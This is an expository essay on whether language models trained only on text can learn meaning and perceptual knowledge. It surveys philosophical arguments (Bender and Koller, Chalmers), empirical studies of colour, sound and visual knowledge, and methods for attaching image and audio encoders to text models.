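Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, brought the worry to language models. These two computational linguists use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. The argument then needs only a few steps:

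1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning from its training.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it's good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it, the octopus can only reply with the kind of compliment B used to send. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what she means.

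When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Any leading chatbot of 2026 would give islander A usable advice, because people have written so much about bears, sticks and self-defence. The octopus had read only the chatter of two islanders. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text would help, and answered that the amount of text makes no difference. It evidently does make a difference to advice about the bear. But they also claimed that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and more reading might not help with that.

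They proposed a test of this second kind. A model is trained on English text and many photographs, with nothing linking them, and is then asked how many dogs are jumping in a new photograph. The closest available result fits their prediction. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which appears to have been trained only on text, barely beat chance at identifying photographs written out as numbers.

Their parallel test with the programming language Java is weaker. They imagined a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and must then work out a program's output without running it. They conceded that this code includes unit tests, which record what a program should return for a given input, but thought that a learner would need special equipment to use them. That seems wrong, because ordinary training already rewards a model for using them. If a file contains both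 a function and its tests, the model can predict the text of the tests better by working out what the function returns.

The example matters beyond Java because it challenges the third premise. Text often records both sides of a relation, such as a recipe and how the dish tasted, a paint's name and its formula, or a musical interval and its frequencies. Bender and Koller would reply that the taste is still only words. They accept that models learn "some reflection of meaning", useful but incomplete, and that a model's internal vectors capture similarity of meaning. They also say that if programs learned to translate accurately from unpaired texts alone, that would show accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If meaning is defined this way, no performance in text could show that a model has it, so the argument doesn't settle how much a model can learn about appearances.

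### Chalmers on thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) responds to a broader argument that language models do not genuinely think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He disputes the premise that thought requires senses by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything and has no mental imagery.

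Chalmers says we can conceive of such a being doing arithmetic, perhaps proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He holds that whatever we can conceive of is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, and he considers five potential reasons. One is the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory experience. He finds good evidence that this is true of some concepts, such as "red", but not of all concepts, such as "two". The other four theories tie all thought to the environment, to tools, to the body or to action, and he rejects them because each is likewise plausible only for some thoughts.

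He admits that these quick arguments are far from conclusive, and many philosophers reject the step from conceivable to possible. He also doesn't claim that any existing model thinks, but if he is right, a lack of senses would not prevent a model from thinking.

A pure thinker would have little to think about besides mathematics, logic, itself and some very abstract hypotheses about what lies outside it. Chalmers therefore adds language. A "pure thinker/talker" reads that Obama is from Hawaii and was president of the United States, and comes to think about Obama by using the name as others do. People constantly rely on other speakers in this way. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. On this view, a model's words are connected to the world through the people who wrote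 its training text.

Bender and Koller's octopus has the same sort of connection to coconuts, through A and B, and they say this connection isn't enough. The question is whether understanding a word requires being able to pick out the thing it refers to. Putnam's elm example suggests that not every word requires this, but Putnam could pick out plenty of other things, and Harnad argued that *some* words do require it.

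Chalmers, too, concedes that a thinker/talker without senses could only partly grasp "red", "loud" and "painful". He compares it with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her life in a black and white room. The thinker/talker would also only partly grasp walking, dancing and arguably space. Both camps therefore expect a text-trained system to know a good deal about colours while missing something. They disagree about whether it lacks a kind of experience or the meaning itself.

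### Text as a kind of perception

Chalmers also questions the premise that language models lack senses. He identifies three parts of the ordinary idea of a sense: it brings in input from the world, comes with experience, and represents things in an analog way, as a picture does. If bringing in input is enough to make something a sense, then a text channel is one.

Text is a perceptual signal for a receiver that can use it, as air pressure is for an ear. For example, if a weather station prints the temperature once a minute, a system reading the printout receives a signal that tracks the temperature outside, without anyone interpreting it first. If receiving those numbers as voltages counts as perception, receiving them as characters should too.

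This argument is sound, but it covers only text that records measurements. Most training text is more like a novelist's description of a cold morning, which also depends on cold mornings, but through the novelist's skin, memory and choice of words. A model using such text is closer to someone hearing reports of the world than to someone observing it.

Chalmers tentatively thinks that a text model might have something like sensory representations when it processes an image written as text. He expects translating between the two formats to be nearly trivial for a powerful model. V4 Pro's results with typed photographs don't support this for text-trained models. He also predicts that a text model and a multimodal model with the same information would do equally well on questions in text, and he cites the very similar marks that GPT-4 got on standard exams with and without images. However, few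 exam questions depend on how something looks, so the marks are weak evidence of perceptual knowledge.

### What text contains about a zebra

A model trained only on text can learn some of what a zebra, Harnad's example, looks like. Written sources describe it as a member of the horse family with black and white stripes, standing a little over a metre high at the shoulder. The model can learn these facts the same way it learns the capital of France.

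Other features are only implied. "Zebra" occurs near many of the words that surround "horse" and "donkey", such as "graze", "gallop", "hoof" and "herd". A model that has learned this pattern can infer that zebras have manes and hooves even if no sentence in its training data says so. Such inferences can go wrong because people write about what is worth mentioning. In Bender and Koller's example, people rarely mention that a dog has four legs, because nearly all dogs do, but they do write about a dog with three. "Zebra" also appears in "zebra crossing" and in medical slang for a rare diagnosis, neither of which involves an animal.

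Almost nobody writes down the finer details of how things look. Zoologists describe how a zebra's stripes run on the flank and rump, but not how wide each stripe is, where it forks or how it bends around a shoulder. An artist could draw many different animals that match every published sentence about zebras. A human reader fills in the missing details from horses and stripes seen before. A model trained only on text has only more sentences to draw on, and none of them specifies what pattern of brightness to expect from a zebra standing behind tall grass at dusk.

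### Colour similarity in text-trained models

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether colour words have the same arrangement in language models as colours do in human vision. It examined BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early language models trained only on text.

For the human side, the researchers used a study in which 51 Americans named 330 colour samples. They placed each sample in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space built so that the distance between two points matches how different the colours look. They kept the 18 most common colour words and averaged the samples that people had called by each name. Beyond a certain distance, colours simply look different, so they converted a distance d into a similarity with

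similarity = exp(−0.001 × d²).

Two colours 10 units apart get a similarity of 0.90, and two colours 50 units apart get 0.08.

The researchers put each colour word into hundreds of plain sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the vectors each model computed for the word. They then used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to check whether words with similar vectors name colours that look similar.

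A separate test fitted a linear formula to predict a colour's position in CIELAB from the vectors of its names. The score is the share of variation that the formula explains, minus the share it explains after the colours are shuffled.

| Source of the word vectors | τ, best layer | τ, average over layers | Linear prediction, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
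| fastText, an older method with one fixed vector per word | 0.23 | – | 0.72 |
| Counts of words within three places of the colour word | 0.17 | – | 0.71 |

A τ of 0.24 means that the model's vectors match human vision about 62% of the time on questions such as which of two colours is more like red, where chance would give 50%. The correspondence is weak but real, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. It grew with model size, from 0.08 for the smallest version of BERT to 0.16 for a mid-sized one. The language models' advantage over fastText on this measure vanishes if we use their average layer instead of their best.

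The linear scores are less impressive than they look. The vectors for all 330 samples are built from the same 18 words, so a sample held back for testing usually shares its names with samples used for fitting. A formula fitted to these samples could score well by assigning each word a position, however the vectors are arranged. This may be why the smallest BERT scored 0.73.

Abdou and colleagues found that the models' representations of warm colour words matched human colour perception better than those of cool ones, perhaps because people talk more precisely about the colours of objects than of backgrounds. The match was worse for colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death". Both findings make sense if the models were learning from traces that perception leaves in how people write. In a preliminary check, two models that had also trained on images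 matched human perception no better.

### Judgments about pitch, taste and other qualities

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in words, to rate how similar two stimuli are. They compared the ratings with those of people who had heard, seen or tasted the stimuli. The six modalities were pitch, loudness, consonants, timbre, colour and taste. The first four all involve hearing, so the study covers three senses and leaves out touch and smell.

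The models' ratings correlated significantly with people's in all six domains. They also reproduced the well-known colour wheel and pitch spiral. Violet sits next to red on the wheel, and the spiral places notes an octave apart close together because they sound alike, even though their frequencies are far apart.

The main weakness is that the models received some of the stimuli as numbers from which the answer can be calculated. A web page's code for a colour gives its amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), orange is about (255, 128, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 255). The distance from red to orange is about 128 and from red to blue about 361, so simple arithmetic shows that orange is closer to red. To do this from the code alone, a model must know something about what the code means, but not much about how colours look. Taste is a better test because it has no such code.

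Marjieh and colleagues were surprised to find that GPT-4, which accepts images, had no particular advantage in colour compared with its other domains. GPT-3 gives the cleanest evidence of what a model can learn from text alone, because OpenAI trained it only on text. Marjieh and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. That seems right for GPT-3, since a better learner could extract more from the same text.

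### The gap in sensory and motor knowledge

Similarity judgments show whether a model puts qualities in the right order. Another method uses ratings of how strongly a word relates to each sense. Psychologists have collected such ratings from people for thousands of words, such as how strongly they experience "thunder" by hearing or "kick" through the action of the foot.

In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave language models the same rating tasks. The version they published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 covers about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were close to people's on matters such as whether a word is pleasant or arouses emotion, further off on the senses, and furthest off on movement. Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone gives "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge". Models trained on images were closer to people on ratings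 related to vision, as one would expect if the gap came from a lack of sight.

That comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in size, data and training method as well as in accepting images. The ratings are also an indirect measure, since they record how much people think they use a sense for a word rather than what they know about the thing it names. Models can also use the scale oddly. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 often gave vision the highest possible rating, and GPT-4o rated hearing, touch and sensations from inside the body higher than people do. Still, the larger models generally followed the human pattern, with GPT-3.5 the exception. GPT-3.5 is the model most likely to have been trained only on text, but it was also older and weaker, so we can't tell which of these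 explains the result.

Images don't seem to close the gap entirely. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 models, two experiments in which people had listed the properties that came to mind for a word. For abstract words, people mentioned sensations, feelings and social situations, and all the models' answers differed from theirs greatly and consistently. Many leading models of 2026 accept images, so text-only training can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the difference might come from having no body, or from the way companies train models to answer questions.

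### Drawing by writing code

In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), Sharma and colleagues tested visual knowledge more directly. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models to write programs that draw subjects ranging from simple shapes to whole scenes, then ran the programs to get the pictures. The models also had to recognise what a drawing program depicts and improve their own drawings in response to written feedback.

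The models could draw many objects recognisably, in several different versions, and newer models did better than older ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drew complicated scenes more accurately in Processing and TikZ, two languages made for graphics, than with two common Python tools. The models had trouble placing several shapes in a specified arrangement, and their drawings were coarse. They were also bad at drawing digits. Although they read many digits, a "7" reaches them as a token with no shape, and hardly anyone writes down that a 7 is a horizontal stroke with a slanting one below it.

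Sharma and colleagues also trained a vision network only on pictures drawn by language models and found that it could interpret real photographs to some extent. The drawings therefore contained usable information about how things look.

A model might, however, have memorised drawing programs that people had posted online. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested this by asking models to draw the same objects upside down or rotated, without the commands that would do it automatically. The models also had to draw a line along what would normally be the top of the object, to show that they had followed the instruction. Across the study's eleven kinds of task, most of which had nothing to do with drawing, performance fell substantially when the researchers changed the usual conditions, but stayed above zero. The models' success therefore came partly from memory and partly from some more flexible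 ability.

The usual doubt about whether a model was trained on images applies to GPT-4, but the result doesn't depend on GPT-4. An image program could recognise V4 Pro's icons, written out as grids of numbers, about half the time.

### Visual ability acquired before seeing images

For *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Han and colleagues trained models of five sizes on different mixtures of text, running more than 100 experiments that used 500,000 hours of processor time. They connected each model to an image encoder only after this training, then trained it briefly on pictures and tested it on visual questions. If two models differed only in their training text, any difference in their scores had to come from that text.

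They found that text gives a model two separable abilities that prepare it for vision. The ability to reason about what is in a picture comes mainly from reasoning-heavy text, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, and keeps improving as the amount of such text grows. Perception, the ability to make out what is there, comes from broad and varied text, and it depends more on the image encoder and the later training with pictures. Text that describes the visible world was essential, but beyond a modest amount, adding more made little difference.

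Surprisingly, mathematics papers help a model with pictures more than extra descriptions of scenery do. This fits the zebra example, because after the first thousand descriptions of a zebra, the next one repeats the same information about its stripes.

The study measured these abilities only after the models had been exposed to images, so it shows how well text prepares a model to learn vision. It is the best-controlled evidence that models acquire something relevant to vision from text, but it doesn't show how much they could do with that alone.

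### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) tries to explain why text should teach a model anything about appearances. It argues that as models get larger, they converge on the same internal model of reality, whichever kind of data they train on, because images and sentences both reflect the same world. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

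Their evidence comes from captioned pictures. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and looked at which items each kind of model placed closest together. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models, the alignment is the average of

|Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k,

the share of neighbours that they have in common. Larger and better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, however, so roughly one neighbour in six was the same. Huh and colleagues themselves ask whether that indicates strong agreement with a lot of noise or simply poor agreement.

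*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports them with further tests of vision-only and language-only models, and finds that the structure these models share reflects fine distinctions that people also make. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) provides a stronger kind of evidence by examining what a model's internal vectors do instead of how they are arranged. For each word, the researchers find the vector that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word when added to its internal state. They take such a vector from a text-only model, rotate it, and add it to the internal representation of one region of a picture in a model that accepts images. The second model's output then names a different object in that region only.

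This closely resembles the map drawn from a table of distances, where the arrangement is right but the direction of north is missing. To find the rotation, the researchers have to match some words in one model with their counterparts in the other. The same rotation then works for words they hadn't matched. Harnad's scheme had the same structure, in that once a few words are grounded by other means, the rest follow. The result suggests that he was right to think a text-trained model lacks the link, and that the missing link may be quite small. The result calls for some caution because a model that accepts images usually contains a language model as well, and we would expect two language models to agree. The researchers also report agreement with plain image classifiers, which partly answers this concern.

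Critics mainly object that similarity scores can be high for uninteresting reasons. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another, using a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. Untrained models scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612, which shows that a similarity score means little without a baseline. The study didn't include vision models, so it doesn't test whether the hypothesis holds between language and vision models, the case that matters most here.

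*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more room for accidental correlations, so part of the reported convergence may be spurious. It also raises a philosophical objection. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a horse is present, but also for cows on dark nights. It is then unclear whether the state stands for "horse" or for "horse or cow in the dark". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and two models could share the state without resolving it. The November experiment partly addresses the problem, because a vector that makes a model report a horse in a particular place has a definite role in the model's behaviour.

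### Which of the tested models had seen images

| Model | Study | Trained only on text? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA | Abdou and colleagues | Yes |
| GPT-3 | Marjieh and colleagues | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | Marjieh and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* | Probably; it took only text, but OpenAI never published its training data |
| GPT-4 | The same three studies | Doubtful; it can accept images |
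| GPT-4o | *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* | No |
| Models built for the experiment | *Learning to See Before Seeing* | Yes, until the researchers added images |

The models known to have trained on text alone are either several years old or small by 2026 standards, so the evidence about them probably understates what text can teach, while the evidence about GPT-4 may overstate it.

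### What text supplies and what it supplies badly

Text conveys well how perceptible qualities relate to one another. Models trained on text learn roughly how colours are ordered, and GPT-3 could judge how similar pitches or tastes are to each other. Text also supplies the facts that people bother to state, the typical features that can be inferred from the kind of thing an object is, and enough about the shapes of common objects for a model to draw them recognisably.

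A text-only model is much worse at exact spatial arrangement, the feel of movement, and whatever is too familiar or too intricate for anyone to describe. Its clearest failure is in recognising things from raw sensory data, which is also the failure with the most practical consequences for a system with a text interface. If Chalmers is right, the model also lacks a full grasp of "red", but no task set in text would reveal this.

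Touch and smell are almost untested. Researchers have asked models how strongly a word evokes these senses, but have rarely asked questions such as whether velvet feels more like suede or silk and compared the answers with judgments people make by touch. No one seems to have put such questions to models of 2026's scale that are identical except that some were trained with pictures and others without.

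## Whether extending a text model to other senses is speculative

DeepSeek V4 Pro could barely recognise a photograph typed out as numbers. The company's next model, V4.1-Flash, receives photographs through a vision encoder. Defenders of text-only models often have upgrades like this in mind when they argue as follows:

1. Engineers could readily connect a text-trained model to a camera or microphone, and it would then see or hear.
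2. If a system lacks an ability only because nobody has connected the input, the lack isn't a lack of intelligence.
3. So a text-trained model's lack of sight or hearing doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig relied on something like the first premise when they wrote that language models could "in principle" handle any modality. Critics make two replies, and often run them together. The factual reply is that the extension is unproven, so the argument depends on a hypothetical system. The conceptual reply is that an ability gained by modification belongs to the modified system, and the original still can't see. Experiments can answer the factual reply, but the conceptual one would stand even if every extension worked perfectly. (Benjamin Spiegel, in his 2025 essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, rejects joining modalities together for a different reason, which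 is that he thinks intelligence has to begin with action in the world.)

### How engineers add images to a language model

Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist Multimodal AI*, describe the usual procedure, which works for sound as well as pictures:

1. A program cuts the signal into pieces, such as the small squares of a picture. A recording first becomes a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment, which the program cuts into short frames.
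2. An encoder turns the pieces into vectors. This is a separate network, usually one that has already trained on many pictures or recordings.
3. A projection converts those vectors to the length that the language model uses for its tokens. It can be as simple as one multiplication by a table of numbers.
4. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the vectors for the words.
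5. If the system is to produce pictures or sounds as well, a decoder turns the model's output vectors into an image or a recording.

The projection has to learn where in the language model's space each picture belongs, and it learns this from paired data, such as photographs with captions. Suppose a picture becomes the vectors i₁, …, iₙ and its caption has the tokens y₁, …, y_L. Training raises

log p(y₁ | i₁, …, iₙ) + log p(y₂ | i₁, …, iₙ, y₁) + … + log p(y_L | i₁, …, iₙ, y₁, …, y_L₋₁).

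This is the ordinary next-token objective with a picture placed before the text. The vectors for a picture of a wet brown dog, for example, don't have to match the vector of any single token.

Developers connect images to language models in different ways. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes more elaborate connectors that learn which parts of a picture to pass on, and models with extra layers inside the language model that take in information from the picture. A few models have no separate encoder and process pieces of the picture much as they process words. Training usually has two stages, one to make the image vectors usable and another to teach the model to follow instructions about pictures.

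### How little had to change in 2021 and 2022

In an early experiment, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, 2021) froze a language model so that none of its 7 billion parameters could change. The model had trained only on web text. They then trained an image encoder on about three million captioned pictures, passing errors in the predicted captions back through the frozen model to the encoder. The encoder learned to turn each picture into just two vectors that the model could use.

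The system, called Frozen, could then answer questions about photographs, although it had trained only on captions. The table shows its accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of such questions.

| Version | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 38.2% |
| Same method, with every training picture blacked out | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Language model also adjusted during training | 24.0% | 29.2% |
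| Whole system trained from scratch on the captions | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Seeing the images added only three to five points to what the system could guess from the questions alone, and a system trained for the task scored 73.8%. But the same design without text training answered nothing correctly (last row), which shows how much that training contributed. In one example, the system was shown an aeroplane and asked who had invented it, and it named the Wright brothers. The captions used general words such as "person" in place of names, so the answer must have come from the text training.

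Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, changed even less. They froze the image encoder too and trained only a linear projection between it and GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters. For one encoder, the projection converted vectors of 3,072 numbers into vectors of 4,096, which takes about 12.6 million parameters, or 0.2% of GPT-J's size. A linear projection can rotate, stretch and combine vectors but do nothing more complicated, so it can work well only if the two networks already organise things in a similar way.

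Merullo and colleagues compared encoders that had learned from different amounts of language:

| Image encoder | What it had trained on | Captions naming the right animal | VQA accuracy, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with written captions | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet | Pictures with category labels | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | Pictures alone | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet, untrained | Nothing | 0.4% | 37.4% |
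| None (the model received only the question) | – | – | 37.0% |

With BEIT, the system did worse at answering questions than with no picture at all. But when it named the wrong animal, that animal still shared on average about 62% of the listed properties, such as claws or stripes, with the right one, similar to the figures for the other two encoders. A text model could therefore get rough information about an animal's appearance from an encoder trained without any words. To name the animal reliably, it needed an encoder trained on labels or captions, so the encoder is part of the reason the connection was easy.

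In 2023, *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* added a linear layer in the other direction, from the language model's vectors into the space of images. This let the system output pictures as well, again with both large networks frozen.

### Captioning pictures with no further training

By 2025, researchers had dropped even the projection. *Text-Only LLM Goes Multimodal*, by Kumar Ashutosh and colleagues at Meta and two American universities, describes MILS, a method that captions pictures, video and sound without further training. To caption a picture, a text model writes about 30,000 possible captions, and a second network scores how well each one fits. The best 50 go back to the text model as text, and it writes improved versions. After ten rounds, the method selects the highest-scoring caption. The text model never receives the picture, only the captions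 that fit it best.

MILS scored higher than earlier methods on METEOR, which measures how well a caption matches captions written by people. The gain was small for images (15.0 against 14.1) and larger for video (14.4 against 11.3) and sound (12.4 against 9.4).

The method is very slow, however. Benhammou, Trautmann and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot, But at What Cost?*, ran the published code on 5,000 photographs and got the same METEOR score of 15.0. The run took almost 117 hours on eight powerful processors and cost $291.66, or about 84 seconds and 6 cents per picture. BLIP-2, a model with a trained connector between its encoder and language model, scored 46.6 on the same photographs in 32 minutes for 65 cents. The comparison favours BLIP-2, whose developers had trained it on captioned photographs, but it also shows that a small amount of such training replaces a great deal of guessing.

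"Without further training" is accurate for the language model but could mislead a reader about the whole system. The scoring network, the only part that processes the images, was already trained on huge numbers of pictures paired with text.

Verma and Pilanci (2025) make a bolder claim in *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading*. They replaced the usual image or audio network with a text-trained one and fed it pieces of pictures or sound directly. Its text-trained parameters helped it classify music, everyday sounds, and small pictures of objects and clothes. This is good evidence that a text-trained network can be reused for other senses. The title overstates the result, because a system needs labelled examples to learn which category is which, and reading doesn't provide them.

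### Kimi K2.5 and early training on images

Companies now extend text models on a much larger scale. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI turned Kimi K2, a text model with about a trillion parameters, into one that accepts pictures and video. The design is the familiar one of encoder, projection and language model, but Moonshot trained the whole system instead of freezing the language model. This training used about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, as many as K2 was originally trained on.

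To find out when pictures should enter training, Kimi Team compared three schedules with the same total amounts of text and image data.

| Pictures enter training | Share of image tokens from then on | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 43.8 | 65.7 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| After 50% of training | 20% | 40.7 | 64.1 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
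| After 80% of training | 50% | 39.0 | 61.5 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Adding images early in training worked better, which helps explain why developers have moved to "native" multimodal models. But a model trained only on text for the first four-fifths of its training ended up within five points of the one that started early on every measure, so long text-only training doesn't seem to keep a model from learning to handle images well.

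Another result suggests that the skills carry over from text. After the joint training, Moonshot taught the model to use tools on pictures with text-only examples. The model handled images by writing short programs to crop, measure or count things in them. Adding examples with pictures at this stage made the results much worse, possibly because good ones were scarce. The model sometimes ignored a picture it needed, and Moonshot corrected this with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers on visual tasks.

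For pictures, then, the factual reply is out of date. Developers have been adding vision to text models since at least 2021, and they sell the results. The same goes for recorded sound and speech. We don't yet know how good the added senses can become, or whether the method works equally well for senses with less data.

### Weak senses and senses that researchers have hardly tried

A model can accept pictures and still see poorly, as GPT-5's low score for visual processing showed. Models have particular difficulty with space. In late 2024, VSI-Bench tested them on videos of rooms, with questions about distances, sizes and routes. People averaged 79%, and the best model scored below 50%. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap, as GPT-6 Astra's lead in recognising typed photographs suggests.

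Video also takes up a lot of context. Kimi K2.5 handles frames in groups of four and compresses each group into the space of one, so a video four times as long fits in the same context. This is sensible, but a system that needs such compression isn't watching continuously as a person does.

Touch and smell are much further behind. Munikoti and colleagues mention ImageBind, a network that brings six kinds of signal into one shared space: pictures, text, sound, depth, heat images and motion-sensor readings. It does not include touch, taste or smell, which lack the huge collections of paired data that the internet provides for pictures.

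Letian Fu and colleagues connected a touch sensor to a language model in 2024, using about 44,000 pairs of touch readings and photographs. People wrote descriptions for only a tenth of the pairs. GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, wrote the rest from the photographs, so the system learned largely from guesses, based on appearance, about how surfaces feel. For smell, a network published in *Science* in 2023 predicted a molecule's odour from its chemical structure. For 53% of the molecules tested, its prediction was closer to a trained panel's average description than the typical panellist's description was. But that network wasn't an extension of a language model, and it couldn't detect anything in the air.

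A text model with the full set of human senses is therefore speculative, but one with only sight and hearing is not.

### Whether training on images improves reasoning in text

The defenders' argument assumes that a text model extended to pictures is the same reasoner with an extra input. This would hold if training on pictures made no difference to how well the model did on tasks set entirely in text. If it improved the model's performance on those tasks, text-only training would have left the model lacking something besides the ability to see.

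In March 2023, OpenAI published exam results for GPT-4 with and without vision. Both versions scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate applicants, vision raised the score from 157 to 163. With vision, the score fell from 36 to 30 on one school mathematics competition and rose from 48 to 60 on another. These figures are weak evidence about reasoning in text, because the version with vision could also see the diagrams in the exams.

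*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) avoided that problem by using only text to test models on the look and sound of language. Larger models hardly improved on smaller ones from the same family, except for GPT-4, the only model tested whose developer had reported training it on images. Training on images could explain GPT-4's improvement, but so could its other differences from its predecessor.

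Kimi Team report gains on text tests after the model's reinforcement learning on visual tasks:

| Text test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7% | 58.9% |

They suggest that practice at counting and reading things in pictures made the model more confident on similar questions in text. The gains are small; 2.1 points on GPQA-Diamond is about four of its 198 questions. There is also no comparison with a model given as much extra practice on text, so the gains might have come from extra practice of any kind.

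*More Than Seeing* (2026) does have such a control, with matched training runs that differed only in whether the visual content was present or removed. At every model size, the two kinds of run had nearly the same average score over 15 text benchmarks. The runs with pictures did better in coding, general understanding and commonsense reasoning. Because the averages were so close, any real gains there must have been small or partly offset by lower scores in knowledge, mathematics or logic.

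An average could hide a benefit on the few text problems where picturing something helps. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) presents a task designed to reveal such a benefit. A short program draws the sides of several rectangles and trapeziums, one line at a time and in shuffled order, and the model has to say how many of each shape there are. This is easy with the finished picture. With only the program, a person would probably sketch the shapes, while the model must work out from the coordinates which lines meet and at what angles.

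The researchers compared models from two families, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, with versions that their developers had extended to images. The extended models did well when given the picture, but when given only the program, they did no better than the text-only originals, with or without worked examples or room to reason step by step. The researchers also looked for visual structure in the models' internal vectors and found about as much in the originals as in the extended versions.

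Singh and colleagues call this "weak multimodality", in which a model can answer questions about a picture but treats text exactly as it did before. Under "strong multimodality", pictures would also change how the model represents text. They achieved some strong multimodality by training a model to compute, from the program, the internal vectors it would have computed from the picture. The model then counted better from text, even on drawings more complicated than those in its training, although its training included no correct answers to the counting task.

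Something similar seems to hold for sound. *AuditoryBench++* (2025) tested models' knowledge of sounds with written questions. Text models and models trained on audio both scored close to chance on questions that required comparing sounds.

*The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, a researcher's essay, goes further. It claims that nobody has seen images improve reasoning in text, and that adding vision often makes such reasoning worse. *More Than Seeing* counts against the second claim, at least when training includes pictures from an early stage. The essay is more persuasive in its explanation, which is that captions leave out so much that a model learns only a loose connection between pictures and words. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each program specified its picture exactly, and pictures did help with text once the training used that match.

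These results are disappointing for engineers but helpful to defenders of text-only models. The extended Qwen and Mistral models reasoned about text no better or worse than before, so whatever general ability they had in text was already there. However, the models are small and somewhat old, and stronger multimodal training might still reveal something that text-only models were missing.

### Sensory substitution and restored sight

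The conceptual reply is right that GLM-5.3 can't see, even though its successor can. If a definition of AGI requires sight, only the successor can meet it. But the reply doesn't settle whether how readily sight can be added to the original model should count towards that model's generality.

People can sometimes learn to use a new kind of sensory input without any change to their bodies. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a television camera to 400 vibrating points in the back of a chair, and blind people who sat in it learned to recognise objects from the pattern on their skin. A later device, The vOICe, turns a picture into sound. It scans the picture from left to right about once a second, using higher pitch for higher positions and louder sound for brighter ones. In a 2012 study, after dozens of hours of training, some people blind from birth could identify letters with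 the device well enough to score above the World Health Organization's acuity threshold for blindness.

These devices are imperfect precedents for adding an encoder to a language model, because their users do the learning. The vOICe follows a fixed rule, and a blind person learns to interpret the result. In Frozen, the language model stayed fixed, and the engineers trained the encoder to suit it. Frozen therefore showed that its language model could use a signal adapted to it, but not that the model could learn a new kind of signal, as a user of The vOICe does.

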